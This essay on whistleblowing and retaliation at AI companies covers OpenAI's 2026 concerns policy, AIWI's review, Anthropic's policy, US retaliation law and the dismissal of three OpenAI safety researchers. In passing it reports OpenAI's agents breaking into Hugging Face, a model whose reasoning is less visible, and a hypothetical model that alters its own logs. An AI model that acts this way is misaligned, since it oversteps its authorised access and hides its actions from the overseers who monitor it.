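The 2026 policy has a separate category for such concerns. Its examples include gaps in testing, weak monitoring and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for models with dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI handles these reports quite differently from reports of misconduct.

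OpenAI aims to reply to a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before choosing a team to investigate. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In cases of retaliation, harassment or discrimination, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

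At OpenAI, a safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which reviews it with experts on the subject. They try to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If so, the review can end there. If not, Compliance may take the issue to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation", and sets no deadline for it.

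This review tests how the company made a decision, not whether the decision was right. If an executive with the authority to launch a model read every test result and then released the model despite a serious danger, the review would confirm that the right person decided with full information. That finding would do little for an employee who thinks the executive was wrong.

OpenAI has some good reasons to treat the two kinds of report differently. Many safety disputes are honest disagreements about evidence, with nobody to punish, and researchers may talk less freely if every disagreement leads to interviews by an investigator. Compliance staff are also poorly placed to overrule specialists on technical questions. But these reasons don't explain the missing deadline, since OpenAI could promise a written answer with reasons within a fixed time without calling the review an investigation.

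The line between the categories is also unclear. OpenAI lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it classes an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who discovers that her team skipped a required test may not know whether her manager skipped it on purpose. Two compliance officers could handle the same report under different procedures. OpenAI could avoid this by treating any reported breach of the framework as possible misconduct until it had established the facts.

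Even the misconduct deadlines are too slow for some safety reports. In the earlier example, the engineer reported the altered logs on 1 March, and her company had until 16 March to notify the state. Under OpenAI's 30-day target, she might not get a substantive reply until 31 March. A safety channel needs an early deadline, perhaps one working day, for deciding whether to keep the model running, and a later one for explaining the decision to the reporter.

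### Anonymity and outside reports

OpenAI's 2024 policy banned staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used its Integrity Line hotline anonymously. The 2026 version omits this ban. An investigator who searched file-access records to find an anonymous reporter would clearly have broken the old rule. Under the new version, the reporter might have to argue that the search was itself retaliation, meant to discourage people from speaking up. OpenAI may have kept the ban in an internal document, but staff would benefit from seeing it in the policy they are most likely to read.

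The 2026 policy also helps staff who report concerns by omitting a request that OpenAI made in 2024. The company had asked staff not to conduct their own review or investigation, in case they compromised the official one. An employee who looked through a few more logs to check her suspicion could have worried that she was disobeying.

The new wording on outside reports is a clear improvement. In 2024 OpenAI said only that it did not prohibit reports to agencies that enforce the law. In 2026 it added that staff may go to an authority without notice, and it explicitly promised not to retaliate against those who do so in good faith. The policy also says that staff can report "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to the California Attorney General's hotline.

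The authorities named in OpenAI's new policy are all public bodies, and its promise does not extend to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. OpenAI justified this by citing the importance of its technology to American national security.

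### What AIWI found

AIWI, the Berlin whistleblower organisation, had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the changes may not be a response to them. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company.

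The larger role for Compliance was one improvement. Transformer had criticised OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against claims by anyone who reported a concern. AIWI also welcomed the separate safety category and the new deadlines, but did not mention that the deadlines apply only to misconduct.

AIWI found several things still missing:

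- **Appeals:** a reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to take the matter to the board's safety committee.
- **Independence:** OpenAI does not explain how free Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and executives.
- **Reports about leaders:** there is no separate route for misconduct by senior management.
- **Enforceability:** OpenAI does not make clear whether staff could enforce its promises where no law protects them.
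- **Legal privilege:** OpenAI gives no assurance that it will not withhold records of its investigation from a later lawsuit by claiming they are confidential legal advice.
- **Monitoring:** OpenAI does not commit to measuring how well the system works or publishing the results.

AIWI also noted that OpenAI's policy omits some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates for reporters and quarterly reports to directors. The law binds OpenAI whether or not its policy repeats these duties, but an employee who reads only the policy will not know what she is entitled to. But OpenAI lets all its personnel use the anonymous line, while SB 53 requires such a channel only for staff with certain responsibilities.

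The most serious of these gaps is probably that it's unclear whether employees can enforce the policy. Where a law already protects a report, the policy mostly repeats that law. The policy adds most for employees whose concerns no law covers, but they may have no way to make the company keep its promise. OpenAI could state that employees can enforce the promise as part of their contracts, though its lawyers would probably object that this exposes the company to many more claims.

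### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had not published its separate policies on breaches of law and other misconduct.

Reports at Anthropic go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer's own conduct. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX, and people at partner organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use the channel. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promises to check compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews.

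A named recipient with authority can act faster than a general hotline. But the officer is presumably involved in many of the decisions staff might question, and a reporter may struggle to tell whether her concern is about the officer's conduct or only about something he approved. Anthropic could let the reporter choose between the two recipients.

The published policy also covers less than an employee might expect. Anthropic's Transparency Hub website, updated in July 2026, describes an emergency system for urgent incidents, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel specifically for breaches of its scaling policy. It also describes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53. The framework covers harmful manipulation, but the scaling policy's capability thresholds do not. An employee who thought Anthropic had skipped a manipulation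 test required by the framework could not tell from this description whether she could use the anonymous channel. Anthropic could fix this by adding breaches of the framework to the list of things staff may report there.

### What other companies have published

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only AI developer graded in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that had published its full policy for raising concerns. The institute reviewed the companies again that November, shortly before Anthropic published its policy.

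| Company | What outsiders could read in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's general Code of Conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation |
| Meta | A code of conduct that refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", which the public cannot obtain |
| xAI | A statement that staff may tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety" |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that mentions whistleblower rules and names the Compliance Officer as the recipient |
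| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No whistleblower policy |

In June 2026, the scoreboard in AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their policies for raising concerns, still listed Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as not having done so. But when the Future of Life Institute asked Google whether its policy was public, Google said yes and pointed to its Code of Conduct, adding that it also had several internal policies on the subject. People outside Google can't tell from the code how long an investigation takes or who conducts it.

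Some companies have resisted the campaign. One sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets, which seems right. A company has a better reason for reluctance if it expects its public promises to be used as evidence in a lawsuit, but employees would benefit from being able to use them that way.

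When a policy is unpublished, outsiders have to rely on what the company says about it. The institute asked whether each policy protected people who went to "regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups" after internal channels had failed. OpenAI and Google both chose "full" protection, but OpenAI's note cited only its protection for reports to government agencies, and its 2024 policy mentioned nobody else. Readers could spot this discrepancy because OpenAI had published the policy. xAI said that it protected only reports to a competent regulator, and that its policy covered violations of law but none of the wider safety concerns on the institute's list.

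### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's latest index appeared in July 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and information from the companies. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. In governance and accountability, the area that includes whistleblowing, the institute gave one company a B and four companies an F.

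These grades are a rough guide at best. The governance grade also reflects factors such as a company's legal structure, so a poor grade does not necessarily mean a poor reporting policy. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less evidence about them. The institute supports AIWI's publication campaign, and AIWI uses the institute's data in its own assessments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected reviewers.

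The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but concluded that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees who have seen their company silence a critic are unlikely to find its policy very reassuring.

### Whether reporting channels work

The largest study of internal reports suggests that companies should want more of them. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits.

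A high number of reports can be a good sign, because the number depends on both how many problems exist and what share of them staff report. Suppose one laboratory has ten problems and its staff report 80% of them, while another has 40 and its staff report 10%. The first laboratory receives eight reports. The second receives only four, although it has four times as many problems, and its managers don't know about 36 of them.

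But the study found a correlation, so more reports may not have caused the better results. A well-run company probably treats its staff fairly, which encourages reports, and also obeys the law, which prevents fines. If so, a badly run company that installed a better hotline might see little benefit. The study also looked at fines and lawsuits over ordinary corporate wrongdoing. A company can release a dangerous model and go years without being fined or sued, so these measures would miss many of the failures that matter most at a laboratory.

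AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. The true share is probably lower, because EQS sells reporting software and companies can only count the losses they know about.

The evidence from AI laboratories is much thinner. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. In a separate anonymous survey, one person found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people took part, and people with a grievance are probably more willing to answer such a survey. The answers show that these problems exist somewhere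 in the industry, but not how common they are.

According to one former insider, their company automatically told managers when somebody took part in training on its reporting process. A laboratory can easily avoid this by training everyone, so that attendance doesn't suggest who might file a report. The fear of subtle consequences is harder to remove. OpenAI's 2026 policy counts deliberately isolating a reporter or reducing their responsibilities as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A poor performance review could be retaliation or honest feedback, and the employee will have trouble proving which.

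Laboratories could produce better evidence. AIWI wants them to publish the number of reports, their outcomes, the share made anonymously and the share of people who left the company after making one. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some such statistics. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its reporting system with METR, but AIWI found no major AI company that regularly published such results.

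The number of reports alone would be easy to misread. If reports fell from 40 one year to ten the next, the laboratory might have fixed its problems or frightened its staff out of reporting. If the share of anonymous reports rose from 20% to 80% over the same period, fear would be the more likely explanation. A small laboratory would have to publish only broad totals, because an entry such as "one report about model evaluations, upheld" could identify the reporter to her whole team.

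### Should staff report internally first?

Laboratories would like to hear about problems first. OpenAI calls the evaluation of safety concerns a "high context endeavor", best done in the ordinary course of research and product work. If an engineer reports unusual logs, her colleagues may know that a harmless software update altered them, and could tell her so in five minutes. If the danger is real, they can switch the model off that afternoon. An official in Sacramento would need days to understand the report and might have no power to act on it.

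Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally first. In 2021 about three-quarters of the people who received rewards from the SEC had first raised the matter inside their companies, according to AIWI. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that nearly all of them tried an official internal channel before approaching the press.

The main objection to internal reporting is that a report can warn the people it is about, as can a duty to notify the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but the investigator later agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The check achieves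 little if that manager approved the decision under investigation.

Reporting only internally can also leave an employee with fewer legal rights. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial misconduct, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, and AIWI warns insiders about this limit.

Critics support their advice with AIWI's report that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. In a hypothetical group of 100 whistleblowers, if 75 reported internally first and 20 of the 100 suffered retaliation, that percentage would mean retaliation against 19 of the 75 (about 25%), compared with one of the other 25 (4%).

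This comparison almost certainly exaggerates the danger. The 75% figure describes people who won rewards, while the 95% figure describes a different group, people who suffered retaliation. Neither includes employees who never contacted the SEC because their companies fixed the problem. If there were 900 such employees in the example, the retaliation rate for internal reporters would fall to 19 in 975, or about 2%, which is lower than the rate for the others. Nobody knows how many there really are. The figures are good evidence that companies sometimes punish internal reporters, but they cannot show which route is safer.

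Whether an internal report is the better choice depends largely on whether senior managers already know about the problem. AIWI suggests that insiders consider this, and whether a report would suit the company's commercial interests. If, for example, nobody has noticed that a model is altering its logs, the managers probably want to know, and an internal report is likely to work. If they have known for a month and left the model running because a launch depends on it, they would learn little from another internal report except who is unhappy.

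An employee who cannot tell which situation she is in should get independent legal advice first. AIWI also runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. The engineer might use it to find out whether altered logs are a known and harmless fault, but only if she can describe them in general terms.

OpenAI does not require staff to notify it before they report a concern outside the company, so they can report inside and outside on the same day. A laboratory that wants staff to come to it first has to offer something an outside authority cannot, such as an answer within a day from someone who can stop the model.

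A laboratory should also give everyone who raises a concern a dated, written receipt that summarises it and that they may keep at home. An employee who is disciplined a month later will need to prove that her managers knew about the report beforehand. OpenAI's two-day acknowledgement could serve this purpose if the company put it in writing and extended it to safety concerns.

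## Telling discipline from retaliation

A dated receipt can prove that a company knew about a safety report, but not that the company dismissed the reporter for making it. People who raise concerns sometimes break rules too, and a laboratory must be able to discipline an engineer who reports a danger and sells a training method the next day. Outsiders often can't tell such discipline from retaliation, so courts have developed ways to infer an employer's reasons from its conduct.

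### What an employee must prove

American whistleblower laws vary, but an employee who claims retaliation generally has to prove that she made a report the law protects, that her employer knew or suspected she had made it, that the employer then harmed her, and that the report helped cause the harm.

Retaliation can take forms other than dismissal. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a railway had moved Sheila White from driving a forklift to dirtier, more arduous work in the same job category after she complained of sex discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether such a move might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining, and held that a jury could find that it would. By that test, moving a researcher from a safety team to an unimportant project could be retaliation.

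Employees who report anonymously have a harder time proving that their employer knew they had reported. A manager who does not know who called the hotline cannot have dismissed the caller for it, and if he guessed, the caller has to prove that he did. Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint maker PPG, alleged that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that a hardware chain would sell it off cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice through an anonymous ethics line, but he also told the supervisor directly that he would not take part. PPG told the supervisor to stop but left him in charge of Lawson, and later dismissed Lawson, citing poor performance.

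A federal judge rejected Lawson's claim under a test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Under that test, the employee presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test for reports protected by section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. Lawson needed to meet only the contributing-factor test, which SB 53 also uses. He could win even if his performance really was poor, unless PPG had clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

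In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not have to prove "retaliatory intent". Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, despite a strong performance review, and said it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not required him to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Under its ruling, a manager who removes a critic only because he thinks her complaints slow the team down has still retaliated, even if he bears her no grudge. In 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, because the judge had told jurors it was enough if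 Murray's report "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him.

| Test | Where courts use it | What the employee must prove | What the employer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing factor | Sarbanes-Oxley; California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Her report played some part in the decision | It would clearly have done the same without the report |
| Pretext | Many discrimination and retaliation cases without direct evidence | The stated reason is not the real one | Nothing, though it must offer evidence of a lawful reason |
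| But-for cause | Retaliation claims under the main federal law on job discrimination | She would have kept her job if she had not complained | Nothing |

Courts often use the last two tests together. The choice of test can change the outcome. Suppose an engineer copied a restricted file and also reported a dangerous model. The jurors are sure that the report made her managers more eager to dismiss her, but think there is a 60% chance the company would have dismissed her for the copying alone. She would lose under the but-for test, because the company would probably have dismissed her anyway, but win under the contributing-factor test, because 60% falls well short of clear and convincing evidence.

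Even the test that is easier for employees to meet requires a protected report. An employer could therefore admit that it dismissed an engineer for talking to a private safety group and probably still win, because that disclosure probably isn't protected.

### Signs of pretext

Managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a complaint, so an employee usually has to rely on indirect evidence. Timing is the most familiar kind. Under California's Labor Code, a court presumes retaliation for many kinds of complaint if the employer acts within 90 days, though the employer can rebut this. If the engineer reported altered logs on 1 March and lost her job on 20 April, the 50-day gap falls within that period. But the timing is much weaker evidence if, on 20 February, her manager had already asked human resources to investigate her copying. The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar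 conclusion in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), where the employer had been considering a transfer before it learned of the employee's lawsuit.

A change in the stated reason for a dismissal is also suspicious. A company that cites poor performance in April and a copied file in September may have invented at least one of those reasons. It may also have learned of the copying after the dismissal, and courts treat that situation separately. Christine McKennon copied confidential documents from her employer, the Nashville Banner newspaper, because she feared it would dismiss her over her age. The newspaper did dismiss her, and learned of the copying only during her lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1995 that the copying could not have been the reason for her dismissal, since the newspaper had not known about it, but could reduce what she recovered.

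Unequal treatment is often the most informative sign of retaliation. Suppose ten employees moved files to personal devices last year. The company warned eight and dismissed two. One of the two had taken model weights, and the other had taken test results and had complained about a launch. If the eight who were warned took similar test results, the company will struggle to explain why it dismissed the employee who complained. This comparison requires a specific rule. If the rule only told staff to "handle information responsibly" and the ten had broken it in different ways, the company could argue that no two cases were alike.

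The lack of a written reason is weaker evidence of retaliation, since most American employers don't have to give one. But without one, the company can choose its reason later, and the employee cannot rebut an accusation she has not seen.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

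The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal chats with him.

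Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. METR had also hired him as a contractor to help analyse records of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had a reason to talk to him. Korbak said they had used both OpenAI's own Slack and Signal. Balesni said he had sent Greenblatt a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said he had first removed company secrets and got OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. Security officers found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

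Each of the three describes a different explanation from OpenAI:

- **Korbak** said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He also told The Wall Street Journal that the company had mentioned contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".
- **Balesni** said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.
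- **Wang** said the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and said she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she said, and reported it immediately.

OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the company's statement of 9 October, which said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and alleged a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only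 reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang having access to the email account. The complaint against Wang must therefore be about how she used that access, but OpenAI has not explained what she did wrong.

The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and to support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for written rules on working with safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi). OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

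### What happened next

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

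On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements partly meet the researchers' request for rules. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. Employees therefore know whether they may speak to Apollo or need to ask first. This rule is clearer than what the three researchers say they had, but much narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

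According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. All three former employees consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. Wang fears that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

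### What outsiders cannot judge

If the researchers' accounts are accurate, several of the usual signs of pretext are present: they had recently disagreed with the company about secrecy and safety, received different explanations, and never got a written one. But one inquiry can find different violations by different people, and a company that suspects a group of leaking will naturally want to remove everyone's access at once. Wiblin, a podcast host, therefore went too far in arguing that giving three people different reasons in simultaneous meetings made the reasons look like pretexts.

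Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, makes a similar argument from timing. Altman had endorsed employee-like access for evaluators on 12 September, and on 29 September, two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising outside evaluation. The timing makes the dismissals embarrassing, but a promise to admit evaluators under contract does not authorize every employee to decide what to tell them. OpenAI had an independent reason to investigate because a leak had been published.

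OpenAI also has a written rule. Its January 2026 policy lists unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and Korbak could have used Slack, which was approved. But Korbak said people across Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic good security. If half of OpenAI's researchers used Signal for work and only these three lost their jobs, the rule would be a poor explanation. Nobody outside the company knows how many used it, or what happened to the other employees its investigators questioned.

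Outsiders also cannot see the messages, the permission that Balesni says he received, or the rules that applied to METR's contractors. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but that does not show whether the researchers sent it to anyone. Korbak had argued internally that METR needed more access, while a vice president, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep evaluators away from the company's intellectual property. It is also not public whether anyone who opposed him on this helped decide on the dismissals.

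Even if all the facts were known, the law might not settle whether OpenAI acted properly. If it dismissed Balesni for talking too much to safety groups, as he claims, the decision might be bad but would probably not be unlawful retaliation, because California law does not protect disclosures to private groups. He would have a better claim if OpenAI dismissed him for what he had told a board member and a senior executive about opaque designs. But SB 53 covers only certain employees and serious dangers, and a court might consider a proposal about future models too general to count as a report of a "specific and substantial danger".

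The public evidence supports a demand for an independent review, but not a confident verdict for either side. The researchers have made specific claims that OpenAI could disprove, which is a reason to take their accounts seriously. But an employee can leave out the most damaging accusation against her, and a company can allege a larger breach that it never has to prove.

### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

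Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers OpenAI dismissed for alleged leaking in 2024, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal. He had also written a memo criticising OpenAI's security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, and had refused to sign a staff letter demanding the board's resignation. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning.

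OpenAI later told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure. If his account is right, the memo was at least a contributing factor, even if he also broke a rule by sharing the document. He would still have had to show that the law protected the memo. A complaint that hackers could steal a company's secrets may not describe any violation of law, and SB 53 did not yet exist.

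OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in early 2026, in a case with no obvious connection to confidential information. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, report that she lost her job within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies this.

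In her case too, the timing is a reason to ask whether the dismissal was retaliation, but it isn't enough to show whether it was. A company must investigate a discrimination complaint even if the accused person has recently criticised a product. To judge the dismissal, an outsider would need to know when the male employee complained, what the investigator found, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar accusations.

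### Why companies say so little

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This protects former employees as well as the company, since a detailed public accusation could make it harder for them to find another job. Anything a company publishes may also become evidence in a defamation or retaliation lawsuit, so lawyers usually advise saying as little as possible.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The suit is about the company's safeguards, not the dismissals, but two of the dismissed researchers investigated the attack, so a detailed statement about their conduct could create legal risk in that case as well. OpenAI also has a good reason to stay silent if the leak concerned a secret design, because it might have to describe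 the design to explain what somebody leaked.

These reasons are much weaker grounds for withholding an explanation from the employees themselves. Giving Balesni a confidential letter would not invade his privacy, and the letter could identify a document by its title and date without repeating its contents. He publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three directly. The fear of a lawsuit still applies, since he could publish the letter or use it in court, but a company confident in its reasons should be willing to accept that risk. OpenAI could also show the evidence to a reviewer bound by confidentiality and publish only the reviewer's conclusion.

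### Procedures that make discipline credible

In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that before a government employer dismisses an employee who has a legal right to keep her job, it must notify her of the charges, explain the evidence and give her a chance to respond. Many public employees in the United States have this protection. Private laboratories have no such duty to staff employed at will, but they can adopt the same steps.

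A written notice should name the rule, the act and the date. It might read: "On 14 August you sent a file named in the attached list to an outside contractor through Signal. Section 4 of the security policy requires an approved app." The employee could reply that her manager had approved it, that the file contained nothing restricted, or that the message came from someone else's phone. She would have no specific claim to answer if the notice mentioned only a "breach of trust".

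A warning could give an employee who has stolen files time to copy more or delete messages. The laboratory can prevent most of this by suspending the accused employee's access, while keeping her on full pay, until she has prepared her answer. Five working days of pay cost very little compared with losing a good researcher through a mistake, and the laboratory can still act within minutes to protect model weights.

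Whoever decides a disciplinary case should not have opposed the employee in the safety dispute. In Britain, the code of practice from Acas, the public body for workplace relations, recommends that different people investigate the case and conduct the disciplinary hearing where practicable. Employment tribunals can increase an award by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignores the code. At a laboratory, separating these roles would not be enough if both people reported to the executive whom the employee had criticised. The laboratory could bring in a senior manager from an unrelated department or an outside lawyer.

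To keep penalties consistent, the decision-maker needs a record of earlier cases. A table could list the rule broken, the type of information involved, whether the act was deliberate, whether the employee reported it herself, and the penalty. Before dismissing someone for using Signal, the decision-maker would have to look up what happened to the last five people who did. A laboratory with no earlier cases could ask what it would do if its most loyal engineer had sent the same message.

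Someone with the power to reverse the decision should review any dismissal of an employee who recently raised a safety concern. A committee of independent directors could do this if it could see the full file, interview the employee, and restore her job or equity. The committee should also compare the dismissal rate among people who raised concerns with the rate for all staff. Suppose that a laboratory dismisses 5% of its staff each year and that 40 people raised concerns last year. If raising a concern made no difference, about two of those 40 would be dismissed. Eight dismissals would not prove retaliation, since some of the 40 may have complained because they were already in trouble, but the committee should read all eight files closely.

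With these steps in place, managers may put off dealing with someone dangerous because the paperwork is unpleasant, and a poor performer may raise a concern to get an extra review. Limiting the full procedure to serious penalties would reduce both problems. A false complaint would delay a dismissal by a few weeks at most, because the reviewer would still uphold it if the evidence supported it.

### Aviation's bargain with people who report mistakes

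American aviation deals with a slightly different problem, people hiding their own mistakes for fear of punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking flight rules. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report incidents and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for most of the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, so people do not have to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

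If a pilot reports a violation, the FAA may still record it, but will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned about it.

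NASA removes names and other identifying details from a report before adding it to its database. It stamps the part of the form that bears the reporter's name and returns it to her so she can prove when she reported. The FAA may not use the report as evidence against her unless it involves an accident or a crime, in which case NASA passes the report, with her name, to the authorities.

In a 1982 decision, the Ninth Circuit read "inadvertent" narrowly. The court compared a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with one who places the cup on the edge of a table. Only the first acts inadvertently, because the second chose where to put the cup, even if he did not mean to spill it.

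NASA has received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. Many pilots probably report partly to protect their licences, and the system is meant to work that way, since NASA learns about the mistake whatever the motive. The volume shows that people will report their own errors in large numbers when reporting reduces their risk of punishment, though it does not prove that the system has prevented accidents.

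### Whether the model would work in a laboratory

Aviation's approach is easiest to apply to accidental security breaches. An employee who emails a document to the wrong address might keep quiet for a month if she expects to be dismissed, while the document spreads. If a prompt report guaranteed her a warning at most, the security team could ask the recipient to delete the document that afternoon. Aviation's ten-day deadline is too long for this, so a laboratory might require a report within one working day of discovering the mistake.

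By her own account, Wang opened an email by mistake in September and reported it immediately, so she would have qualified for such protection. OpenAI's claim of repeated violations would then depend on whether she had opened other messages deliberately, and whether she had reported those too. The same protection would probably not help Korbak, because he chose to use Signal, even if he thought it was allowed. He needed a clear rule beforehand on whether he could use it.

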